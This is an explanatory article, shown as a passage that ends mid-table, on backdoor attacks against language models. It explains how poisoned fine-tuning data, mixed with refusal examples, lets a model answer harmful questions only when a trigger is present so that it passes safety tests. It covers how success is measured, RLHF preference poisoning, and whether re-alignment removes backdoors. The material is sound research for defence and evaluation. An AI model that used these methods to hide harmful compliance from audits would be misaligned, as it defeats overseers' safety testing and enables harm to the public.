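# Backdoor attacks that plant harmful question-answer pairs in fine-tuning data

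## Fine-tuning, refusals and how backdoors are measured

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. An attacker can plant one by adding examples to the fine-tuning data, the smaller set of examples a developer uses to train an existing model further. To get past the model's safety training, the attacker adds harmful questions that contain the trigger, paired with answers that comply. The resulting model answers harmful requests that contain the trigger but still refuses them without it, so it can pass an ordinary safety test.

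Different organisations now often collect the data, train the model and build the application, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). Few of them can check everything they receive from the others, which leaves an opening for backdoor attacks.

### Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Developers first pre-train the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and then fine-tune it. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are questions or instructions, each with the answer the developer wants, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that those answers become more probable. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety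 Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write the quantity that training minimises, the loss, as

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $D$ is the fine-tuning dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$. Each example in $D$ is a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens. The answer's token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and the tokens before it are $y_{<t}$. The model assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ to the correct next token, given the question and the answer so far. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the least likely tokens have the most influence on training.

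The fine-tuning loss doesn't depend on who wrote an example or whether its answer is a refusal, and it uses the question only as context for predicting the answer. Suppose a dataset contains some harmful questions that are refused and others that are answered in full, and an odd phrase occurs only in the questions answered in full. The phrase is then the best available clue to which kind of answer comes next. The weights that minimise the loss use that clue, so this kind of backdoor needs no special training procedure.

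Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. As *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) explains, LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$, trains two much smaller matrices $A$ and $B$, and uses $W' = W + AB$ in place of $W$. People can share the small matrices as a separate file, called an adapter, which others can attach to their own copy of the model.

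### How safety alignment produces refusals

A pre-trained model continues harmful text about as readily as any other text. Safety alignment is the further training that makes it refuse harmful requests. This includes supervised fine-tuning on harmful questions with refusals as the answers. Developers usually add training on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model on the compared pairs.

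Refusals usually begin with one of a few stock phrases. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, the 330 harmful instructions in a test set named HEx-PHI, and 96.1% of its responses began with one of two phrases expressing apology or inability. For one of Google's Gemma models, 96.7% of responses began with the same phrase. They also tested the version of Llama-2-7B without safety alignment, which had not been trained to refuse. It gave harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions, but for only 2.1% when they forced its responses to begin with the most effective of the refusal phrases they tried.

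Much of the alignment therefore affects only the first few words of a response. Qi and colleagues confirmed this by comparing aligned and unaligned models token by token on harmful answers. The models' predictions differed most at the start and much less later on. They attribute this to training, which does little to encourage deeper alignment. People who write example refusals do not begin by complying, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal seldom produces the half-harmful answers that RLHF would penalise. Fine-tuning can also undo this alignment quickly. When the same team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-answer pairs, the share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six weight updates. Both model families are now old, and the exact percentages may not hold for later ones.

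### Backdoors and lost refusals

That last experiment removed refusals altogether, which differs from planting a backdoor. NIST calls fine-tuning that strips out refusals "fine-tuning circumvention", while a backdoor poisoning attack makes a model show a behaviour of the attacker's choosing when the input follows a certain pattern. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. They class abnormal behaviour as a backdoor if an explicit condition in the input controls it and the model is otherwise normal, and they call it alignment drift if the model's safety has shifted across the board. Drift can happen without an attacker. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten harmful examples, but they also found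 a smaller loss of safety after fine-tuning on popular datasets not designed to do harm. One attack can both plant a backdoor and cause some general weakening of safety.

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has added or altered. In the backdoor experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the fine-tuning data contains poisoned examples, harmless instructions with helpful answers, and refusal examples, which pair harmful questions that lack the trigger with refusals. The refusal examples keep the harmful behaviour conditional on the trigger. Without them, training on harmful answers can teach the model to comply with harmful questions in general, as it did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

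A trigger can be a strange word, but Li and colleagues also list long templates, topics, a change of language and even numerical vectors. They suggest thinking of a trigger as a condition on the input. NIST notes that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the model would misbehave in front of ordinary users and reveal the backdoor. Somebody also has to supply the trigger when the model is running, so the attacker needs some influence on the finished model's input as well as its training data.

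*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) illustrates the pattern with a harmless backdoor. Khilar trained small models to name the correct capital of a country even when the user suggests a wrong city. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put a short phrase before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. The resulting models corrected mistaken users unless the phrase was present, in which case they repeated the mistake.

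### What the attacker can see and change

Attack papers differ widely in how much power they assume the attacker has, and a result that depends on a powerful attacker may not hold for a weaker one. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use "poisoning" both for attacks that only tamper with data, which they call data poisoning, and for attacks in which the attacker runs the training, which they call model poisoning. Most papers on harmful question-answer pairs assume one of three levels of attacker access.

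A supplier contributes some of the data, perhaps as a contractor who writes examples for a developer or a volunteer who adds to a public dataset. The supplier sees and controls only those contributions. The developer controls the rest of the dataset, the training settings and the weights, and may also filter the data or mix in any quantity of clean examples. Once the model is public, the supplier can use it like anyone else. Souly and colleagues study this attacker and identify contractors as one way to insert poisoned data, though they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of such infiltration less closely than tampering with public web pages. Experiments can also overstate what a supplier could do, because many data-poisoning papers assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, as Fendley and colleagues observe.

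Companies that keep their model weights private sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads a dataset and gets access to a model trained on it. An attacker using such a service writes every example, including the refusals, and can question the resulting model freely, but never sees the weights and has little control over the training. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, they could change only the number of passes over the data. The provider sees the full dataset and can screen it with a guardrail model, a classifier that flags harmful text. The provider can also test the fine-tuned model before the customer gets to use it. The attacker needs a trigger only to get the model past this test, because fine-tuning can remove refusals without one.

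A publisher who releases a finished model, or an adapter for one, can see and change everything, including the loss and individual weights. Unlike a supplier or a customer, a publisher can therefore use an attack that depends on a modified loss. People who download the model usually receive no training data, so they can't screen it. But they can inspect the weights, run as many tests as they like and fine-tune the model again, and the publisher has no control over what they do.

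### The measures

The central measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test questions that the model answers. For backdoors it takes two measurements. Let $q_1, \dots, q_n$ be the test questions, $M$ the model, $T$ the operation that adds the trigger to a question, and $J$ a judge that returns 1 if a response complies with the question and 0 if it does not. Adapting the general definition that Fendley and colleagues give, the two rates are

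$$R_{\text{without}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i, M(q_i)), \qquad R_{\text{with}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i, M(T(q_i)))$$

Many papers reserve the name "attack success rate" for the rate with the trigger, and some call the rate without it the harmfulness rate.

Clean accuracy has two meanings. The older one, which Zhao and colleagues take from text classification, is the model's accuracy at its ordinary task on inputs without the trigger. Khilar uses the term this way. The backdoored models in that study answered about 88% of plain questions about capitals correctly, but followed the user's error in nearly every case when the trigger was present. Souly and colleagues use the term for the share of prompts without the trigger on which the planted behaviour does not appear. On harmful questions, that is one minus the attack success rate without the trigger, and it does not measure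 how well the model does arithmetic or writes a letter.

Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when given phrases that resemble the trigger but don't match it. High near-trigger accuracy means that few similar phrases activate the backdoor, so people are less likely to discover it by accident. Papers also report the poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples that are poisoned rather than the absolute number.

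### Why judges disagree

All of these rates on harmful questions depend on the judge. The cheapest kind looks for keywords, which works only because refusals are so formulaic. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), a defence paper, counts an attack as successful whenever the response contains none of a fixed list of refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a stricter version with 30 phrases, in which the response must also be at least ten characters long and not be a provider error message. This kind of judge costs nothing to run and gives the same result every time, so the 2026 study could apply it to about 215,000 responses.

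A keyword judge can miss harmful answers and can also count harmless ones as harmful. A model may give the harmful answer and then warn that the activity is illegal, which the judge will record as a refusal if "illegal" is on its list. The judge will also record a successful attack if a model declines in words that are not on the list. In an example from Qi and colleagues (2023), a user asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism. The model wrote an article that reviewed the evidence and found no link, but the keyword judge counted it as harmful because it contained no refusal phrase.

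The alternative is to have another language model grade the response alongside the question. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the provider's usage policy and a scale from 1 to 5, and counted only responses that scored 5, meaning full compliance. Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o with a yes-or-no version of the grading prompt from StrongREJECT, a published test of harmful compliance. The percentages below are from the 2023 experiments, which used both kinds of judge to grade GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to the same harmful questions. Alpaca is a public dataset of ordinary instructions. Its rows use a different system prompt, which is the standing instruction that precedes a conversation.

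| State of the model | Keyword judge | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.55% | 1.8% |
| After 10 harmful examples | 76.97% | 88.80% |
| After 100 harmful examples | 90.91% | 91.80% |
| Before fine-tuning, Alpaca prompt | 11.21% | 5.50% |
| After one pass over Alpaca | 44.55% | 31.80% |

The keyword judge overestimates attack success when the model is still fairly safe and underestimates it when the model complies but adds a disclaimer. Some of the difference between the judges comes from the threshold, since a response that GPT-4 scores 4 contains prohibited content but does not count as a success. Among the disagreements they examined by hand, Qi and colleagues report that people sided with GPT-4 on the harmless articles. Tools that look for toxic language did far worse than either judge. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged about 10% of responses from a model for which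 GPT-4 counted 88.80% as harmful, because instructions for a crime can be polite. The same model may therefore have an attack success rate of 80% under one judge and 90% under another.

### One hundred questions

The following numbers are invented. Three models each receive the same 100 harmful questions twice, once unchanged and once with the trigger added, and a reliable judge counts how many each model answers.

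| Model (invented figures) | Answered without trigger | Answered with trigger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Backdoored model | 4 | 91 | 87 |
| Model that has lost its refusals | 92 | 93 | 1 |

A tester who asks the questions only without the trigger measures rates of 2% for the safe model and 4% for the backdoored one. With 100 questions, chance moves a rate near 4% by about two points, so the tester can't tell the models apart. A paper that reports only the rate with the trigger can't distinguish a backdoor from a general loss of refusals. The backdoored model scores 91%, and the model that has lost its refusals scores 93%, even though the trigger makes no difference to it. Only the 87-point gap between the rates with and without the trigger identifies the backdoored model.

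Clean accuracy in the older sense does not distinguish the three models, since each might get 88 of 100 ordinary quiz questions right. In Souly and colleagues' sense, their clean accuracy is 98%, 96% and 8%. The 8% reveals the lost refusals, but the backdoored model still looks safe.

The choice of judge can change the measured gap between harmful answers with and without the trigger. Suppose that 20 of the backdoored model's 91 harmful answers with the trigger end with a warning about the law, and that 5 of its 96 refusals without the trigger use unusual wording. A keyword judge would count those 20 answers as refusals and those 5 refusals as harmful answers, giving 71 harmful answers with the trigger and 9 without, a gap of 62. The backdoor would still be obvious, but comparing this gap with another paper's 87, measured with a different judge, would be meaningless.

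A backdoor test should measure the gap between how often a model complies with harmful requests with the trigger and without it. It should then compare that gap with the gap in the same model before the suspect fine-tuning, or in a copy fine-tuned on clean data. Some strings of text, which attackers find by automated search, make even untouched models comply with harmful requests, so a trigger of that kind would produce a gap in the safe model too.

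In a 2023 paper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture of poisoned examples and refusal examples. The model gave harmful responses to 4.2% of their test questions without the trigger and 63.3% with it. They could measure both rates because they had chosen the trigger. Defenders, as Li and colleagues point out, typically know neither the form of the trigger nor which examples carry it, so they can measure only the rate without it. They have almost no chance of guessing the trigger if it is an arbitrary phrase. One of Khilar's example triggers is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, which allows nearly six quintillion sequences of that length.

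## From wrong labels to harmful answers, 2017 to 2023

The earliest backdoors made a classifier give one wrong label. About six years later, researchers published the first attacks that make a chat model answer harmful questions. The experiments from those years used image classifiers, small text classifiers and early instruction-following models, the newest of which were Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023. Newer models have superseded all of them, so the percentages below may not hold for current systems.

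### A trigger that flips a label

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train an image classifier. The customer specifies the network's structure, gets back a set of weights, and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on images the company has never seen. A company that wants to plant a backdoor must therefore return a network that classifies ordinary images about as well as an honestly trained one would, but gives the company's chosen label whenever an image contains the trigger.

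The customer fixes the network's structure, so the attacker can't add a second network to detect the trigger and override the first. A single network must both classify images and respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues found that ordinary training produces weights that do both. They copied some of the training images, drew the trigger on the copies, changed their labels, and trained the network on the originals and copies together.

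Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on handwritten digits, which a network without the backdoor classified with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a bright pixel or a small pattern in one corner. They tried all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the networks gave the attacker's label for at least 99.9% of images with the trigger. Some of the filters in the network's first layer appeared to respond only to the trigger.

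They then backdoored a detector for US traffic signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. Depending on the sticker, the backdoored detectors classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for the detector without a backdoor. The team also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

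Part of the backdoor survived when Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. When the original network had no backdoor, the trigger reduced accuracy much less, from 72.7% to 70.2%. This test counted errors of any kind, so it doesn't show that an attacker could still choose which wrong label the network gives after retraining.

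Two years later, Dai and Chen (2019) did the same with text in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*. They used an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text one word at a time, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Their trigger was a whole sentence. With a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time and had little effect on the model's ordinary performance. Dai and Chen assumed a weaker attacker than the dishonest company in the image experiments, one who knew nothing about the model's structure or the training algorithm and had access to only a small amount of the training data.

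Papers on classifiers usually give an "attack success rate", which is the share of inputs from other classes that the model puts in the attacker's class when the trigger is present. A program can calculate it by comparing labels, without a judge. A rate of 95% on film reviews therefore can't be compared with a chat model's attack success rate, which is the share of harmful questions it answers.

### Poisoning instruction data

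By 2023, many developers were using instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on a large collection of tasks, each written as an instruction with an input and the correct output. A model trained this way can often carry out tasks that were not in the collection. Developers wanted as many examples as possible, and some came from crowdworkers, customers and volunteers, so an attacker could contribute poisoned examples. A few of these in one task might also affect how the model performed others.

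In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) poisoned the fine-tuning data of Tk-Instruct, a family of models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The trigger was an ordinary name, and they wanted the model to treat any text that mentioned it as positive. They trained on ten datasets for judging sentiment or toxicity and put poisoned examples in five of them. To test the backdoor, they inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen other datasets. With 100 poisoned examples, the model labelled 92.8% of these texts positive, and its accuracy on ordinary texts didn't drop. Each training dataset supplied about 500 examples, so the 100 poisoned ones made up roughly 2% of the training data.

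The labels on those 100 examples were wrong, which a person checking the data could notice. Wan and colleagues therefore also tried correctly labeled examples, many of them barely positive texts. One hundred of these led the model to mislabel 55.6% of the test texts, and 400 led it to mislabel 77.6%.

In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task when the name appeared. They drew on 756 training tasks and tested the models on 119 others. When a text contained the name, the poisoned model often replied with a single character. Its outputs averaged 2 characters, compared with 27 for a model trained on clean data. The effect spread to new tasks only when the poisoned examples came from many different tasks. When the same number of examples came from just two tasks, inserting the name lowered scores by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1-point drop for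 the clean model.

Wrong labels also stand out during training, because a model that has learned the task assigns them low probability, so their loss is high. Wan and colleagues trained a model for two passes over the data and then discarded the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss. This removed half of the poisoned examples, and after retraining the model mislabelled 35.2% of the test texts. But after six passes the model had learned the poisoned examples as well, and removing half of them would have required discarding 53.2% of the data. The defence paper *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) cites this work as evidence that instruction tuning is vulnerable to poisoning, especially when the data come from human annotators or open sources.

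An attacker can also leave both the texts and the labels unchanged. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) changed only the instruction that came with each text, so that a particular wording of the task became the trigger. They trained FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model, on four datasets poisoned this way, covering film reviews, hate speech, emotions in tweets and types of question. With the most effective kind of instruction, the model gave the attacker's label to 88% to 99% of inputs from other classes, depending on the dataset, and 95% on average. The best of five older methods, all of which altered the texts, averaged 46%. Xu and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models give more weight to the instruction than to the text that follows it. They also obtained high rates with Llama 2 and GPT-2.

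These backdoors carried over to 15 datasets of other kinds. A model poisoned to answer "yes", meaning positive, for every film review might also answer "yes" when asked whether one sentence followed from another. Xu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B to output fixed toxic strings, with success rates above 92%. The rates were about as high for meaningless strings of letters and digits, which suggests the model had memorised the strings.

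In the same study, a model with safety training was harder to poison. On three of the datasets, the base version of Llama 2 70B gave the attacker's label for 83% to 97% of inputs. The chat version, which Meta had trained with RLHF, did so for 46% to 76%. Adding a few correctly answered examples to the prompt lowered the rates further. But even in the hate-speech task, the model only classified harmful text. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that all their poisoned data came from classification tasks and leave open-ended answers to future work.

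Open-ended answers have no correct label for an attacker to flip, a difference from earlier poisoning attacks that *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) emphasises. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, found a way to define the attacker's aim without one. The attacker picks a topic and a hidden instruction, and the backdoored model answers questions on that topic as if the user had typed the hidden instruction as well. They write this as

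$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $M$ is the model, $x$ is what the user typed, $p$ is the hidden instruction, $\oplus$ joins the two, and $X_t$ is the set of all requests on the chosen topic. The poisoned examples pair requests on the topic with answers written to follow $p$, while $p$ itself appears nowhere in the data. Ordinary users activate the backdoor whenever they raise the topic, so the attacker needs no access to the model's input once training is over.

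Yan and colleagues tested this on Alpaca 7B, a version of Meta's first Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. With 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the data, the share of negative answers about a US politician rose from 0% to 40%. With 520 examples, it reached 44.5%. At that number, negative answers about an AI company rose from 6% to 72%, but those about abortion rose only from 10% to 32%. The team attributes the smaller rise to the large amount of pre-training data about abortion, which they say makes what the model has learned about it harder to override. In another test, the hidden instruction was to add a particular harmless line to Python programs. The line appeared in 39.6% of the model's answers to Python problems and 3.0% of its answers about Java.

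The biased answers were also lower in quality. GPT-4's average rating of the model's responses about the politician fell from 7.3 to 5.3 on a ten-point scale, while its ratings for general requests barely changed. Yan and colleagues based a defence on this drop, using ChatGPT to rate every training example and removing those with low ratings. This reduced the planted behaviour to about the level of a clean model in four of seven attacks and weakened it in the other three. Telling the trained model to avoid bias hardly changed the opinions it expressed.

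If a trigger is a common word, people will sometimes activate the backdoor by accident. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by splitting the trigger in two, with one word in the instruction and another in the input. They assumed an attacker who controls training and publishes the model. The target was again a fixed output, either a class label or a sentence containing a malicious link, added to the end of the answer. They tested five open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters: LLaMA-7B, Llama 2 7B, OPT, GPT-J and BLOOM.

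At a reported poisoning rate of 3% on a dataset of emotional messages, LLaMA-7B gave the attacker's label for every test message with the complete trigger, and for at most 2.06% of messages where part of the trigger was missing or in the wrong place. At a rate of 1%, it gave the attacker's label for only 28.1% of messages with the complete trigger and for up to 16.7% of those without it.

These rates understate how much of the data the attacker altered, because they include only examples with the complete trigger. To teach the model to ignore partial triggers, Huang and colleagues added five more sets of the same size, in which the trigger was incomplete or misplaced and the answer was normal. At the reported 3%, the attacker added about 18 altered examples for every 100 originals, or about 15% of the resulting dataset. This is easy for a publisher who controls the training but would be much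 harder for a supplier.

Results are mixed on whether larger models are easier to poison. In the first experiment by Wan and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled more than twice as many texts as the 770-million-parameter one. Fendley and colleagues highlight that result as a concern because models keep getting larger. But in Wan and colleagues' second experiment, the largest model was more robust, losing 25 points on average compared with 37 for the smallest. Huang and colleagues found that larger Llama models needed more poisoned examples. When Yan and colleagues moved from 7 to 13 billion parameters, the attack on opinions hardly changed and the attack on code became weaker. The tasks and target behaviours also varied, so these results don't support a general rule.

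### From one output to any harmful question

In all of these attacks, the attacker decides in advance what the model should produce, whether a label, a fixed sentence or an opinion about one topic. Someone who wants a chat model's help with a crime instead needs answers that fit their questions. They can't put every question in the training data, and they wouldn't need the model if they already had all the answers. The backdoor therefore has to work on harmful questions that aren't in the poisoned examples.

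With $M$, $T$ and $J$ again standing for the model, the addition of the trigger and the judge, a backdoor in a classifier succeeds on an input $x$ if

$$M(T(x)) = y^*$$

where $y^*$ is the label the attacker has chosen, the same for every $x$. A backdoor in a chat model succeeds on a harmful question $q$ if

$$J(q, M(T(q))) = 1$$

and the attacker wants this to hold for any $q$, including questions absent from the data. Many different responses would satisfy the second condition. Researchers therefore need a judge to measure success, and they have to test the model on new questions.

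The second aim is less difficult than it looks, because the poisoned examples don't have to supply the harmful knowledge. A chat model has usually learned a good deal of harmful information in pre-training, and safety alignment in models of that period mainly affected the first few words of a response. The examples therefore only have to train the model to stop refusing when the trigger is present. This would explain how a hundred examples could affect answers on subjects that none of them mention.

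The person who activates the backdoor also differs. In the attack by Yan and colleagues, members of the public activated it unknowingly and received slanted answers. Here, the attacker or somebody the attacker has told about the trigger types it, and the victim is whoever that person then targets. Qi and colleagues foresaw further dangers in models that act on a user's behalf, such as unauthorised financial transactions.

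### A backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues published one of the first attacks of this kind. They wanted to show that a backdoored model could pass a safety test. They had already used 100 harmful question-answer pairs to remove most of the refusals from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but any provider that tested the result would have noticed. For the backdoor, they added a three-word trigger to each of the 100 harmful questions, mixed the pairs with 100 refusal examples from a public safety dataset, and uploaded all 200 examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

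The test consisted of 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibited. None of the instructions appeared in the fine-tuning data. The percentages below are from the GPT-4 judge.

| Fine-tuning data | Test questions | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Without trigger | 1.8% |
| 100 harmful pairs | Without trigger | 91.8% |
| 100 harmful pairs and 100 refusal examples | Without trigger | 23.0% |
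| 100 harmful pairs with the trigger and 100 refusal examples | Without trigger | 4.2% |
| 100 harmful pairs with the trigger and 100 refusal examples | With trigger | 63.3% |

The trigger raised the number of harmful responses by 195 out of 330. The increase was somewhat smaller when measured with a keyword judge, from 5.8% harmful responses without the trigger to 56.7% with it.

The refusal examples worked better when the harmful questions in the training data carried a trigger. Without a trigger, 100 refusal examples reduced the rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%. When the data included a trigger, the rate on ordinary harmful questions was 4.2% with the same number of refusal examples. This is probably because the untriggered data contains similar questions with opposite kinds of answer, and the model can't fit both well without a trigger to distinguish the questions. The backdoored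 model therefore looked safer in an ordinary test than the model without a backdoor, even though both had trained on the same number of harmful answers.

This result also counts against a defence the same team had considered, in which the provider adds its own refusal examples to every customer's dataset. Those examples help when the customer's data simply weaken the model's refusals, but an attacker who uses a trigger can succeed despite them and may even benefit from them.

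The experiment tested only one model and one trigger. Half of the training examples were poisoned, which is possible for a customer who writes the whole dataset but not for someone who supplies a small part of a large one. The published comparison also omits the original model's result with the trigger added. Three meaningless words probably wouldn't have made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply without the fine-tuning, but the comparison doesn't rule this out. Even with the trigger, the backdoored model was less compliant than the one fine-tuned only on harmful pairs, at 63.3% compared with 91.8%.

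OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data did not stop any of Qi and colleagues' attacks at the time. But the harmful content was easy to recognise, since GPT-4 gave all 100 original pairs its highest harm score. The team told OpenAI about the findings before publication and noted that the company might change its safeguards in response.

### Poisoning human preferences

The attacker in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment wrote the answers that the model learned to imitate. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, November 2023) considers an attacker who can only choose between answers that a model has produced. This attacker is an RLHF annotator, whose job is to write questions and pick the better of two answers. Annotators' choices train a reward model, whose scores then guide the chat model. The attacker writes harmful questions that contain the trigger and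 always picks the more harmful answer.

If the attack on the reward model works, it reverses the model's preference whenever the trigger is present. For a question $p$, a harmless answer $x_s$ and a harmful answer $x_h$, the attacker wants the reward $r$ to satisfy

$$r(p, x_s) > r(p, x_h) \quad \text{and} \quad r(p + \text{trigger}, x_s) < r(p + \text{trigger}, x_h)$$

Rando and Tramèr call a backdoor universal if its trigger leads a chat model to give harmful answers to any question, including questions on subjects the poisoned data don't cover.

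They simulated the attack with a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The reward model was easy to corrupt. Before poisoning, the 7B reward model scored the harmless answer higher in about 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. With the trigger, that share fell to 42.5% after they poisoned 0.5% of the data (212 conversations), and to 28.2% after they poisoned 5%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. All seven triggers they tried gave similar results.

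To carry the backdoor over to the finished chat model, Rando and Tramèr needed about ten times as much poisoned data. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only once they had poisoned at least 5% of the preference data, or roughly 2,100 conversations. Poisoning 3% was enough if they doubled the length of the reinforcement learning, though the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough if all the poisoned questions were about one subject, but then the backdoor had little effect on other subjects.

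Poisoning RLHF is harder than poisoning supervised fine-tuning because RLHF has two stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, an attacker can dictate the exact words the model learns to produce. In RLHF, an attacker working as an annotator can only choose between existing answers, and those choices train the reward model. The chat model then writes new answers during reinforcement learning, and the annotator cannot control how the reward model scores them. The chat model learns the backdoor only if it writes harmful answers to questions containing the trigger and the reward model scores them highly. A higher poisoning rate helps because it strengthens the reward model's reversed preference and puts more of these questions in the chat model's training. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates some bad data because honest annotators often disagree.

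They describe a rate of 5% as probably impractical, and even that figure depends on the developer using the same questions in both stages and not checking the annotators' choices, two assumptions that favour the attacker. However, preference data are supposed to contain harmful questions and answers, since they teach the model which answers to avoid. This helps the attacker, because a filter that looks for harmful text would also flag the honest annotators' work.

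Rando and Tramèr used a clean reward model to score responses to 224 test questions with and without the trigger. They did not report the share of harmful questions that the model answered, so this backdoor's strength can't be compared directly with that of the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor. They also ran a check that was missing from the October experiment, and found that the trigger had no effect on models trained on clean data.

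The two studies appear to conflict over supervised fine-tuning. Rando and Tramèr also trained Llama 2 7B on their poisoned data without the reinforcement learning stage, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. The backdoor did not extend to new questions, and they concluded that RLHF makes the backdoor universal. But Qi and colleagues had used only supervised fine-tuning, and their backdoor worked on most of 330 new questions.

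Several differences between the experiments could account for this. Qi and colleagues started from a finished chat model that already refused harmful requests, so their examples only had to teach it an exception. Rando and Tramèr started from a pre-trained model that had not yet learned to refuse. They also poisoned a much smaller share of their data and measured harm differently. Neither study varied these factors one at a time. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result still shows that a backdoor can extend to new harmful questions without poisoned human preference data, at least in a model that has already had safety training.

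## Whether backdoors survive further safety training

A company that receives a suspect model can fine-tune it again on refusals to restore its safety, a step called re-alignment. The company doesn't need to know the trigger, or even whether the model has a backdoor. If re-alignment removed every backdoor, a provider could apply it to all models as a precaution, and attacks like the one on GPT-3.5 Turbo would matter much less. Researchers have tested re-alignment repeatedly since late 2023, and their results range from complete removal of the backdoor to almost no effect.

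### Re-aligning backdoored chat models

Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, first tested harmful fine-tuning without a trigger. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 on 87 harmful question-answer pairs, either alone or mixed with 400 harmless conversations. They then asked the models 300 new questions from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. GPT-4 judged the responses and counted an attack as successful only if the response contained substantive harmful content, not just a promise to help.

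The fine-tuned models answered between 94% and 100% of the harmful questions, so any safety audit would have exposed them. They were also easy to repair. When Cao and colleagues re-aligned them on 20 refusal examples, plus 400 harmless conversations for the Llama models, the attack success rate returned to 0% in every case.

Backdoors with short triggers passed the audit. When the trigger was absent, the backdoored models refused 91% to 100% of the AdvBench questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 100%, compared with 85.3% for the original model. Cao and colleagues then re-aligned the models at three levels, each with more passes over the data than the last. The table gives the attack success rate with the trigger present, both for a trigger made of a few unrelated words and for one that was a familiar phrase. They tested Vicuna, another open chat model, only with the unrelated words.

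| Model and short trigger | Before re-alignment | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, words | 94.7% | 42.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, phrase | 72.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, words | 97.3% | 24.0% | 7.0% | 2.7% |
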